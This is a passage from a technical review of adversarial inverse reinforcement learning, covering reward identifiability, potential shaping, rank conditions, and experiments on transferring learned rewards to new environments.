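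Kang credits the same result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved it for dynamic discrete choice in 2002. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to continuous states and actions, where the reward can also take any value on steps that the demonstrator has zero probability of taking. More data does not resolve this ambiguity. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to choose one representative reward and proves how accurately a finite record of demonstrations determines it. This makes the estimation problem well defined, but the chosen reward may not be the demonstrator's.

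### The two-part score

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to a set of possible dynamics, if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every one of them. To find such a reward they let the discriminator see the next state, and they built the shaping formula into the score:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The discriminator is otherwise unchanged, and logistic regression trains g and h together. The data don't label which part is reward and which is shaping, so the split relies on giving g only the current state as input. h then has to capture anything that depends on where an action leads.

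Their first theorem assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics meet a linking condition. Any state-only reward that explains the behaviour then equals the true reward plus a constant, so it is disentangled under all dynamics. Conversely, they argue that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must be state-only. A third theorem applies the first to AIRL in environments without randomness.

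The converse is too broad as stated. The proof moves a reward from one action to an earlier one in a three-state environment and then swaps two actions, much as in the table above. This rules out rewards that depend on the action, but not all rewards that depend on the next state. For example, r(s) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state, yet by the shaping theorem it has the same optimal policy as r(s) under any dynamics.

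### Why the split recovers the reward

Kang gives a full version of the recovery proof. It assumes that the true reward depends only on the state, that the environment is deterministic, that every state appears as a next state, that all states are linked, and that training has reached equilibrium exactly. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

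1. With a state-only reward and a certain next state s′, the soft value equations give Q*(s, a) = r(s) + γV*(s′). The advantage is therefore r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s).
2. At equilibrium f equals the advantage, so g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s).
3. Write δ = g − r for the error in the reward part and Δ = h − V* for the error in the shaping part. Subtracting one side from the other leaves δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0 for every possible step.
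4. If s can lead to either x or y, the equation holds for both. The terms in s are the same each time, so Δ(x) = Δ(y).
5. Chains of links carry this equality from state to state. Since all states are linked, Δ is the same number c everywhere.
6. Putting c back into the equation gives δ(s) = (1 − γ)c.

So h = V* + c and g = r + (1 − γ)c. The shaping part h is the value function plus a constant, and the reward part g is the true reward plus a constant. The constant in g does not change which behavior is best unless the agent can end the task early. In that case, if it is positive, it gives the agent a reason to prolong the task.

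The two-state example meets the conditions, since A can lead to A or B. A maximum entropy demonstrator has soft values V*(A) = 12.41 and V*(B) = 13.41, and from either state it chooses the action that leads to B 71% of the time. At equilibrium f is therefore −0.34 for steps that end in B and −1.24 for steps that end in A. The two steps out of A share the term g(A) − h(A), so the difference of 0.90 between their f values equals 0.9 × (h(B) − h(A)), which puts h(B) 1 above h(A). Setting h(A) = 0 gives g(A) = −1.24 and g(B) = −0.24, which differ by 1, as the true rewards do.

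After the swap, a new policy trained on g still prefers B. A policy trained on f, whose values are stored by state and action, instead acts as it would have before the swap. It chooses "switch" in A and "stay" in B 71% of the time, so it spends 71% of its time in A.

### What fails without each condition

**A state-only reward.** If g could also depend on the action, every h would fit, because g(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) − γh(s′) + h(s) would offset it. With h = 0, g is again just the log-probability of the demonstrator's actions. Restricting g to states prevents this, but the restriction is wrong if the demonstrator cares about actions. Suppose that switching states reduces the demonstrator's reward by 0.5. Its preference for B over A is then stronger when it starts in B than when it starts in A. But the two-part score gives B the same advantage over A, 0.9 × (h(B) − h(A)), from either starting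 point. No g and h fit the behaviour, so training cannot reach the equilibrium that the proof assumes. Demonstrators often care about the effort or fuel an action uses, so the condition excludes many ordinary motivations.

**Deterministic dynamics.** In a random environment, the score f may be unable to match the advantage, because h(s′) depends on which next state occurs and the advantage of an action does not. Fu and colleagues suggest reading f as a single-sample estimate of the advantage. Even if that estimate is right on average, the reward may still be wrong, because step 3 of the proof then constrains only the average of Δ over next states, and two actions can have the same average without Δ being constant.

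When dynamics are random, two different state-only rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, even if all the states are linked. Suppose there are three states, left, middle and right. From any state, one action leads to the middle, and the other leads to the left or the right with equal chance. A demonstrator whose reward is 0 in every state is indifferent between the actions. So is one who gets 1 on the left, 0 in the middle and −1 on the right, because the rewards on the left and right average 0. The two rewards would lead to different behaviour if the agent could choose to go left. Fu and colleagues state their first theorem for random dynamics as well, but in the proof they infer that next states have equal potentials after showing only that the averages are equal.

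The right requirement, which Kang calls completeness, is that only a constant function has the same average under every action in every state. A 2024 variant of AIRL by Zhan, Wu and colleagues replaces h(s′) with its average under a learned model of the dynamics. Kang notes that this lets the score match the advantage, but that completeness is still needed to identify the reward. Many random environments satisfy completeness, and Fu and colleagues recovered the true reward in a small test with randomly drawn transition probabilities.

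**Linked and covered states.** The walker's commute shows what happens when an environment has too few branches. Suppose the street, the café and the river path are states, each with its own reward. Home leads to the street or the café, so those two are linked. The river path can be reached only from the café, and the café leads nowhere else, so the river path is linked to no other state and the error Δ can take a separate value there. If Δ is −2 on the river path and 0 elsewhere, step 3 gives δ = +1.8 at the café and −2 on the river path, and the learned reward attributes the walker's liking for the river to the coffee. AIRL cannot tell these two rewards apart, even with perfect training and unlimited data.

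A grid can also fail the linking condition if the agent must move at every step. On a chessboard where the agent moves one square up, down or sideways, a black square leads only to white ones and a white square only to black ones. The two colours are never linked, so the recovered reward can favour one colour by any amount. Letting the agent stay put links them. Fu and colleagues point out that adding this option in every state is enough in any environment where the agent can get from each state to every other. At states that never appear as next states, such as the walker's home, h is undetermined, and so is g.

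**Exact equilibrium.** Until the learner matches the demonstrator, the best f also contains the log of the visit ratio, log(d_E(s)/d_π(s)). This term depends only on the state, so it becomes part of g in the two-part score. Suppose the discriminator is perfect but the learner in the two-state example still acts at random, spending half its time in each state, while the demonstrator spends 71% of its time in B. The term then adds 0.35 to g(B) and subtracts 0.55 from g(A), so the recovered gap between the states is 1.9 instead of 1.

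Fu and colleagues found it hard to train a new policy from scratch on the reward from the end of training, because that reward had adapted to the latest policy and no longer gave the signal that had guided earlier ones. They also trained the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds, which they say only partly solved the problem.

### A rank condition in place of links

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL against several criticisms, including that the linking condition is too idealised. They propose a different condition. Suppose the recovered reward is r(s) + b(s). For both rewards to explain the same behaviour, there must be a function u of the state such that, for every action a,

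b(s) = γE[u(s′) | s, a] − u(s)

They average this over the demonstrator's actions and write the result as b = (γP − I)u, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities between states and I is the identity matrix. They require P − I to have rank n − 1, where n is the number of states. They then consider the equation (γP − I)u = 0, let γ approach 1, and conclude that u must be constant. In that case b is constant too, and the reward is right.

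The argument does not work. For any γ below 1, the matrix γP − I is invertible, because no eigenvalue of P is larger than 1 in size. Its rank is therefore n, not n − 1, and the only solution of the equation is u = 0. More seriously, the equation sets b to zero, which assumes that the recovered reward is already correct. The actual equation has b on the left, and any u solves it for some b. The original equation limits u because it must hold for each action separately, and averaging over actions loses that information.

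An example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) confirms that the condition is not sufficient. In an environment with two states, the agent moves to state 0 with probability 75% whatever it does, and only state 1 has a reward. P − I has rank 1, as the condition requires. But since actions make no difference, the demonstrator chooses at random, and a reward with the opposite sign would lead to the same behavior.

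Zhang and colleagues offer a counterexample to show that the linking condition is too weak. It has three states. The process never leaves the first or third once it enters them, and the middle one leads to each of the three with probability 1/3. All the states are linked, but P − I has rank 1 instead of 2, so u need not be constant, and they conclude that AIRL fails. However, every u they consider solves (P − I)u = 0, so by their own formula b is zero and the recovered reward is exactly right.

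P does not determine whether AIRL can recover the reward in this environment, because different sets of actions can produce the same P. If the middle state has three actions, each leading with certainty to a different one of the three states, and the demonstrator uses them equally, then Kang's proof applies and AIRL recovers the reward. But if every action in the middle state leads to each of the three states with equal probability, the demonstrator's behaviour gives no information about those states' rewards.

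Let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a. A correct test stacks the differences T₁ − T₂, T₁ − T₃ and so on into one tall matrix. Behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank n − 1. The condition goes back to Cao and colleagues, and Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) made it easy to check in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The two-state example passes the test, but the left, middle and right example and the environment where actions make no difference both fail.

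The later paper *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) calls its rank condition necessary and sufficient, and argues that it almost always holds in large environments. The proof draws the whole matrix P at random and shows that, as the number of states grows, P − I has one singular value of zero while all the others approach 1. Such a matrix describes an environment where the agent can jump from almost any state to any other, whereas in a maze or a robot each state leads to only a few neighbours. The analysis allows for some obstacles, but in the paper's simulations the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers widened. Even when the condition holds, it does not guarantee that the reward can be recovered.

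### Does an entropy bonus spoil the reward?

The 2024 papers also try to explain a practical puzzle. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is a policy optimisation method that reuses old experience and adds a bonus for entropy. It makes AIRL better at imitation, but several groups found that the rewards from this combination transferred badly. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang and colleagues prove that a reward learned with SAC contains an extra term:

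r′(s) = r(s) + γE[u(s′)] − u(s) + γαE[log π*(a′ | s′)]

Here α is the weight of SAC's entropy bonus and π* is the demonstrator's policy. The last term depends on that policy, and therefore on the original dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), whose standard form has no such term.

The extra term appears because the proof inconsistently uses a value equation without entropy for the true reward and one with entropy for the learned reward. If the demonstrator follows the maximum entropy model, as AIRL assumes, both equations contain the entropy, and it cancels. If the demonstrator instead always takes the single best action, log π* is zero for that action and the extra term vanishes, but then no finite reward could make a SAC learner behave the same way.

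PPO does not remove entropy from AIRL either, because the learner's reward, f − log π, already includes an entropy bonus whatever the optimiser. SAC adds a second one, which could do harm in a different way from the one in the theorem. With a perfect discriminator and α = 1, if the demonstrator chooses between two actions 80% to 20%, the learner would settle at 67% to 33%. The learner never quite matches the demonstrator, so part of the visit ratio remains in g.

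The later paper drops the entropy explanation and attributes the problem to variance from reusing old experience. Its formula for that variance includes a correction factor, the ratio of new to old action probabilities, that SAC does not normally use. Both papers report that rewards learned with PPO transferred better in their experiments, so the practical advice may be sound even though neither explanation is convincing.

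### Knowing the reward of one action

Econometricians usually settle the ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is already known. In John Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, the action is replacing the engine, whose price is on record. Call this action a₀ and suppose its reward is zero. The identity log π = Q − V then gives

V(s) = −log π(a₀ | s) + γE[V(s′) | s, a₀]

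V is the only term in this equation that can't be observed. The equation's single solution is the value of always taking a₀ with −log π(a₀ | s) as the reward. The remaining rewards follow from r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]. Kang prefers this method to AIRL's restrictions because it allows random dynamics and rewards that depend on actions, and doesn't require links between states.

He calls the assumption a normalisation because it does not limit which behaviour the model can fit. But it matters whether the assumption is true when the reward is reused in a new environment. In the two-state example, an observer who knows that the reward for staying is 0 in A and 1 in B recovers all four rewards correctly. An observer who assumes that it is 0 in both states gets V(A) = 12.41 and V(B) = 3.41, and from these a reward of 9 for switching in A and −9 for switching in B. This is the shaped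 reward introduced earlier, which sends the agent to the wrong state after the swap.

### Demonstrators in different environments

An observer can also watch people with the same reward in different circumstances. If the two-state demonstrator still heads for B after the swap, the observer can reject the shaped reward, because it predicts that the demonstrator will stay in A.

Cao and colleagues proved that two demonstrators with the same reward are enough to determine it up to a constant, if their discount factors or their environments differ sufficiently. (They also generalised earlier conditions by Kim and colleagues for tasks of fixed length.) Rolland and colleagues turned "sufficiently" into a rank test. Each demonstrator leaves n unknown values, so there are 2n unknowns. Because the reward is shared, each state and action gives one equation:

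log π₁(a | s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a | s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)]

The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of this system has rank 2n − 1. This holds even when the reward depends on actions and the dynamics are random. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. The rank condition also held on a 100-square grid where the two demonstrators differed only in how often their moves went astray.

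The rank test always fails if the state includes something that no action affects, such as the weather or the stock market. However many demonstrators there are, their choices cannot show how much they value it. This is harmless as long as the agent cannot control it in the new environment either, so Rolland and colleagues derive a weaker test of whether every reward that fits the known environments will also give the right policy in a particular new one. In a model of company investment with 400 states, the rank was 552 instead of the 799 needed, but the rewards that fitted two levels of random variation in the company's productivity passed the weaker test for a third, much higher level. On a grid with wind, four demonstrators were enough to predict behaviour under any other distribution of winds.

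These results assume that the discount factors are known. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where they are unknown. In a toy problem with two demonstrators, the researchers found a reward that reproduced both policies for every pair of discount factors they tried. About 40% of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks.

### What a finite record can guarantee

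The rank test gives a yes-or-no answer that assumes the demonstrators' policies are known exactly, but real demonstrations reveal them only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour add a second demonstrator to their two-state example, in an environment where actions in one of the states make a slight difference, of size β. For any β above zero, the pair passes the rank test, so perfect knowledge of both policies would determine the reward. But when β is small, the reward with the wrong sign still explains the first demonstrator exactly and the second almost exactly. In a third environment, where the agent can control where it goes, a policy trained on that reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible return, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 10.

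They replace the rank test with the angle between two subspaces of rewards. Each subspace contains the shaping terms that demonstrations cannot reveal in one of the two environments. Constant rewards lie in both, so the second principal angle, θ, measures how far apart the subspaces are once that shared direction is excluded. If each demonstrator is within ε̂ of optimal for the recovered reward, then in any new environment the resulting policy loses at most a constant times ε̂ / sin²(θ/2). When the angle is small, halving it makes this bound about four times looser.

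With a single demonstrator, which is AIRL's usual situation, the paper guarantees transfer only to environments whose dynamics are similar to the original, unless the reward is restricted. The constants in its bounds are also very large. For the entropy bonus that AIRL uses, they grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, two actions and rewards no larger than the weight on entropy, the product of just two of the factors is about two trillion. The bounds are worst-case, and the paper leaves open how far they can be tightened. In the paper's test, one demonstrator faced a north wind on a grid and the other an east wind. Stronger winds widened the angle between the environments, and the recovered rewards then transferred better to a south wind and to a grid with rearranged controls.

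## Tests of whether a recovered reward can be reused

The proof that AIRL recovers the true reward assumes that training ends exactly at equilibrium. Neural networks trained on finite samples do not reach that point, so researchers can only measure how good AIRL's rewards are by experiment. The usual experiment is reoptimisation, in which researchers freeze the learned reward, discard the policy that AIRL trained alongside it, and train a new policy on the reward from scratch. They can train the new policy in the original environment or in a changed one. The changed environment is the harder test, because a reward that only describes the demonstrator's habits should still work in the original.

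### The original experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on problems small enough to solve exactly. Each had 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities, and the only reward was 1 for taking any action in state 0. AIRL recovered this reward when g depended only on the state, but recovered a shaped advantage when g could also depend on the action. They then drew new transition probabilities and trained a new policy on each recovered reward. The policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, while the one trained on the state-action reward did only slightly better than choosing actions at random.

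Two larger tests used simulated bodies. In the first, a point had to reach a target in a small maze. It had to go left around a wall during training and right in the test, because the wall had moved. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learned to run forwards, and the researchers then shrank and disabled its two front legs. In both tests, the demonstrations came from a policy trained on the true reward, which AIRL was not given. The scores are means over five runs, and higher is better.

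| | Maze with a moved wall | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| New policy trained on a state-only reward from a trajectory discriminator | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAIL's original policy, with no retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

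In the maze, AIRL's state-only reward was almost as good as the true one. The state-action reward favoured the old route, which was now blocked. With the disabled ant, only the state-only reward produced any forward movement. The healthy ant had run sideways, but the disabled one turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs. No demonstration contained this gait, so the reward had captured something about moving forwards, not just the demonstrator's leg movements.

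Still, the ant earned less than half of what it earned with the true reward. Both retraining runs used TRPO, so the gap comes from the learned reward, which was either wrong in places or harder to learn from.

### What the state-only restriction costs

Fu and colleagues also compared AIRL with GAIL at imitation, using 50 demonstrations per task and no change of environment. They let AIRL's reward depend on actions, since it did not have to transfer. The two methods performed about equally well. On the healthy ant, AIRL scored 1238.6, GAIL 1358.7 and the demonstrators 1537.9. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 1839.8, GAIL 1642.8 and the demonstrators 1811.2.

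Restricting the reward to the state makes it transferable, but it lowered AIRL's score on all four tasks. The loss was small on a pendulum and a swimmer, and 12% on the ant. On Half-Cheetah, which needed no transfer, the score fell by about half, from 1839.8 to 891.9. The standard reward for Half-Cheetah subtracts a penalty for effort, which a state-only reward cannot represent. The standard ant and swimmer rewards do too, so this probably does not explain the whole gap.

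### Retraining in the original environment

A learned reward should at least work in the environment it came from, where potential shaping does no harm.

Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that AIRL's rewards often failed this easier test. They wanted to speed up reward learning across related tasks, and tested AIRL on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each of the two peaks. The car gained 100 points for reaching the goal flag and lost 100 for touching the decoy. They scored both the policy that AIRL had trained alongside the reward and a new policy trained on the frozen reward with PPO. Training the new policy failed from most random starting points, even when AIRL's own policy performed well.

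Gleave and Habryka's charts show near-optimal results when the goal was always on the same side, but each value is the best of five runs, so one success is enough to produce a good score. When the goal changed sides at random between episodes, AIRL could not reliably learn a good policy even from 100 demonstrations, although the state included the positions of both flags. Gleave and Habryka suspected that AIRL works well only when there is one main way to do the task. They compared this to mode collapse, the tendency of adversarially trained generators to produce only a few of the kinds of output in their data.

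Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, tested AIRL on much larger states. An Atari game gives the learner 28,224 numbers at each step, compared with 376 for one of the more demanding simulated bodies. With eight demonstrations from a trained policy, their best versions came close to the demonstrator's performance on Catcher, a simple game of catching falling blocks. On the racing game Enduro, their basic version of AIRL scored zero. Improved versions scored points, but far fewer than the demonstrator's 400 or more.

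These scores are for the policy that AIRL trained together with the reward, so they do not test reuse. But Tucker and colleagues also measured something that would make a reward unreliable. They showed the discriminator new runs by the same demonstrator. A discriminator that can only guess would attribute half of this behaviour to the learner, but theirs did so more than half the time. It had partly memorised the particular demonstrations it was trained on. Adding learner samples from several recent rounds reduced the problem without removing it. (They write that AIRL had omitted older samples, but Fu and colleagues had included them.)

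### Why a frozen reward can fail

AIRL corrects mistakes in the reward as the learner encounters them, but only during training. If the learner moves towards a state whose score is too high, the next round of classification lowers that score.

Suppose the walker has a third way to work, past a building site, which she never uses. Early in training, the learner tries it, gets a very low score from the discriminator, and then avoids it, so later rounds contain no examples of it. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so updates for the street and the café also change the building site's score. The return from this route could drift up to 3, compared with 1 for the street and 1.8 for the café. The existing learner might never discover the higher return because it no longer takes that route, but a new policy starts by trying every route. Trained on the frozen reward, it would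 go past the building site on 70% of mornings.

A frozen reward can also give too little guidance. A new policy starts by acting randomly, in states that the discriminator may not have seen since its first few rounds. The final reward only has to separate the demonstrator from a learner that already behaves almost identically, and making such fine distinctions does little to guide an untrained policy.

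Both problems can occur without a change in dynamics, and restricting g to the state removes neither. Changing the environment makes both worse, because the best new route may pass through states that neither the demonstrator nor the learner visited. In the maze and ant tests, Fu and colleagues used a linear g, a weighted sum of the numbers describing the state, and a neural network only for h. A linear function cannot drift upwards at one building site while staying the same everywhere else. This may partly explain why their rewards still worked in retraining when the neural network rewards of Gleave and Habryka often did not. However, a linear g can express only simple goals.

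### Separating the reward from the retraining

Zhang and colleagues cite later studies by Arnob (2020), Xu and colleagues (2022) and Hoshino and colleagues (2022), which found that AIRL's rewards transferred poorly even with soft actor-critic (SAC) in place of TRPO. They argue that these studies used an unsuitable optimiser, either for learning the reward or for retraining, and recommend PPO for the first and SAC for the second.

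Their theoretical argument against learning the reward with SAC is unconvincing, but their experiment is useful because it separates the two stages. When a new policy performs badly, the reward may be poor, or the optimiser may have failed to make use of a good one. Zhang and colleagues tried PPO and SAC at each stage, which gives four combinations, and ran each of them five times on five pairs of environments:

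| Reward learned in | New policy trained in |
|---|---|
| Maze with the opening on the right | Maze with the opening on the left |
| Maze with the opening on the right | A more complicated maze |
| A maze with a double layout | The same more complicated maze |
| Healthy ant | Ant with disabled legs |
| Healthy ant | Ant with legs twice as long |

Learning the reward with PPO and retraining with SAC worked well on all five pairs, and came close to the performance of SAC trained on the true reward. Retraining on SAC-learned rewards did poorly with either optimiser. Retraining with PPO on a PPO-learned reward succeeded on the first pair of mazes, but retraining with SAC was notably better overall. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from the retraining rather than the reward.

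Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their success depended on when they froze the reward. In the maze, they took the reward at five random points between 4 and 5 million training steps, and again at 5 million. For the ant, whose reward was still changing after 4 million steps, they did the same between 9 and 10 million. All these rewards transferred well. The conclusion also changed little whether they used 10,000 or a million demonstrated steps.

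This is good evidence that AIRL can produce stable, reusable rewards. But all the tasks are variants of the two in the original paper, where the demonstrator wants to reach a place or move forwards. The experiments don't include goals as complicated as those in Enduro, or the two-flag task on which Gleave and Habryka had trouble.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

Retraining is slow, and the result depends on the optimiser as well as the reward. When the true reward is known, one can instead compare the learned reward with it directly. Comparing their raw values is unreliable, because two rewards can differ by a constant, a positive scale factor or potential shaping and still have the same optimal policy.

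Gleave and colleagues designed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance to ignore all three differences. They introduced it in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). The first step puts each reward into a standard form, which *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation* (2024) writes as

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)]

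The capital letters are random states and actions, drawn independently from distributions the researcher chooses. Suppose r includes the shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The first expression inside the average contributes −γΦ(s′) and the second +Φ(s), which cancels both parts of the shaping. The remaining terms are averages of Φ, which also cancel.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards. Correlation ignores constants and positive scale factors. The distance is

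√((1 − ρ) / 2)

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

In the two-state example, the shaped reward adds a potential of 10 at B. If the shaping depends on the state the agent reaches, the EPIC distance from the true reward is 0. If a table lists the same values by state and action, the distance is 0.91, with states and actions drawn uniformly. The two versions are identical in the original environment, but only the table leads the agent to the wrong state when the actions swap effects. The distances differ because EPIC also includes next states that the original dynamics would never produce.

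Gleave and colleagues proved that the distance sets an upper limit on regret, the return an agent loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. In their experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one also predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in environments not used to learn it.

For two rewards that depend only on the state, such as the true reward and AIRL's g in the recovery proof, the standard form reduces to a multiple of the next state's reward minus a constant. The EPIC distance then depends only on how well the two rewards correlate across states. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a similar simplification for tasks that reward reaching a goal, and notes that the distance depends on the chosen distribution of states. If the recovered reward is too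 high at one building site among thousands of ordinary streets, the correlation barely changes, but a new policy may go straight to that site.

EPIC's successors address two of its weaknesses. EPIC draws the next state independently, so many of the steps it compares are physically impossible, and a learned reward can have arbitrary values on steps absent from its training data. Wulfe and colleagues' DARD distance (2022) uses an approximate model of the dynamics to keep the comparison close to realistic steps. Skalse and colleagues' STARC distances (2023) bound worst-case regret from above and below, so a small distance guarantees small worst-case regret and a large distance guarantees large worst-case regret.

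Researchers have also used EPIC during training. *Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching* (2022) includes it in the optimisation objective, and the 2024 paper on Pareto inverse reinforcement learning uses it to regularise learned rewards.

### Rewards from diffusion policies

Some methods from 2026 recover a reward without adversarial training. They start from a diffusion policy, which generates an action by refining random noise step by step. To do so, the policy learns how a small change in an action would change log π_E(a | s). In the maximum entropy model, log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), and V does not depend on the action, so the same change in the action changes Q by the same amount. This determines Q up to an unknown constant in each state, as with potential shaping.

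In *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fit Q in this way. They then choose the unknown numbers so that the implied rewards are small and Q is zero in states where the task has ended. They compute the reward as r = Q − γV, where V is the value of the next state. Many rewards fit the behaviour, and the one selected by keeping rewards small is not guaranteed to be the demonstrator's.

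Chen and colleagues trained a new SAC policy on each method's reward in the original maze and simulated kitchen environments. Their method, LFIRL, gave the best or nearly the best result in most settings. In six tasks, they also compared learned and true rewards on the same states and actions, using Pearson correlation, which compares the values, and Spearman correlation, which compares only their order.

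| Method | Average Pearson correlation | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| ML-IRL, which fits the reward by maximum likelihood | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| DIFO, which uses a diffusion model as the discriminator | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| AIRL | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| IQ-Learn, which learns Q directly | 0.53 | 0.64 |

AIRL ranked fourth of nine methods on the first measure and third on the second, so it remains a respectable baseline nine years after publication. Its Pearson correlation ranged from 0.44 in the kitchen to 0.77 in the largest maze. These correlations are harder to interpret than EPIC distances because Chen and colleagues did not remove shaping before comparing the rewards. Strong but harmless shaping would therefore give a reward a low score. A high score in the original environment also does not guarantee that the reward will transfer.

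Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* that the unknown number added to the reward in each state also matters for retraining. Their network outputs an energy, which is low for actions the demonstrator prefers. They prove that a perfectly fitted energy ranks the actions within a state correctly, but that energies in different states are not comparable. They then trained new policies with SAC for 200,000 steps on two simulated robot tasks. Progress stalled early when the reward was the raw energy with its sign reversed. When they first subtracted the average energy of 16 random actions in the same state, the new policy performed close to one trained on a detailed version of the true reward. It succeeded 95.3% of the time on one task.

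Ji and colleagues attribute the improvement to rewarding transitions between states, but their formula uses only the current state and action. Centring more likely helps by removing large, arbitrary differences between states, which would otherwise attract the agent to some of them. Like an advantage function, the centred reward mainly compares the actions available in the current state. This is enough for reoptimisation in the original environment, where they tested it, but gives little reason to expect good behaviour under different dynamics.

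### Transfer to a thousand new environments

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested transfer more thoroughly than the maze and ant experiments did, but in much smaller problems. They generated sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave every method 100 demonstrations. They tested the results in 1,000 new environments with the same true reward but different dynamics. The table gives the worst loss of return among the 1,000, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the evenly varied sets, every pair of training environments differed by a similar amount. In the uneven sets, some were close together and others far apart.

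| Method | Evenly varied training sets | Unevenly varied training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learned in deliberately chosen environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward learned by cycling through all ten environments | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Demonstrator's actions copied from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward from GAIL's discriminator, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

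A reward learned in one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions from that environment, even though copying ignores the new dynamics. With the evenly varied sets, learning from all ten environments cut the loss to about a sixth. With the uneven sets, cycling through the environments barely beat copying, and only choosing them deliberately gave a clear improvement. The method chooses by estimating which parts of the reward are still uncertain and would affect behaviour in the available environments. It then selects the environment where a demonstration is expected to reveal the most about those parts.

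These problems are small enough to solve without neural networks or approximate policy optimisation, so the poor results from a single environment reflect the ambiguity of the reward and the limited data rather than a failure of retraining. The rewards were also allowed to depend on actions. AIRL's state-only restriction is meant to remove this ambiguity, and Villin and colleagues did not include AIRL in the comparison, so their results give more reason for caution about unrestricted rewards than about AIRL's state-only version.

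In a second experiment, with 100 random mazes, deliberate choice needed 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. Deliberate choice often selected mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A demonstrator that cannot reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that all the places it can reach are equally rewarding. In a solvable maze, the demonstrator heads for a goal, so it is harder to tell whether the places along the way are also rewarding.

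## The cost and stability of training at larger scale

Fu and colleagues presented AIRL as a scalable method. "Scalable" can mean that a method needs little interaction and computation, that it handles many states and actions, or that it works with many agents. AIRL does not list states or compute the normalising constant, so it can run on simulated robots that are far too complex for tabular methods. But it needs a great deal of interaction, and its training is often unstable.

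### Where the cost comes from

Each reward update in AIRL compares the demonstrator's steps with recent steps by the learner. The learner then changes, so its recorded steps go out of date and it has to run in the environment again. Ordinary reinforcement learning also needs many steps, but its reward stays fixed, while an AIRL learner has to keep adjusting to a reward that changes during training.

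Demonstrations make up a small part of the data needed for training. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) notes that GAIL can learn most simulated robot tasks from as few as 200 demonstrated steps, but the learner may need 25 million steps of its own. In one of the paper's tests, replacing TRPO with PPO reduced this to about 10 million. A physical robot taking 20 steps a second would have to run continuously for two weeks to collect 25 million. AIRL needs a similar amount of data. Zhang and colleagues treated the reward as learned only after 4 million steps in the maze and 9 million for the ant.

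### Reusing old experience

TRPO and PPO learn from data collected with the current policy and then discard that data. Off-policy methods, such as SAC and the related TD3, keep past steps in a replay buffer and learn from each one many times. Kostrikov and colleagues trained the policy with TD3 and drew the discriminator's samples from the same buffer. On average, this cut the required interaction with the environment by a factor of ten.

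The buffer mixes the behaviour of all past policies, so the discriminator no longer compares the demonstrator with the current learner. In principle, giving more weight to the steps that the current policy is more likely to take can correct for this. The weights are hard to estimate and can vary widely, so Kostrikov and colleagues left them out, and imitation still worked well.

Omitting the weights does more harm in AIRL, because its discriminator contains the current policy's probabilities. Write μ(a | s) for the action probabilities in the buffer. Leaving aside differences in how often each state occurs, the best score is

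f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) + log π(a | s) − log μ(a | s)

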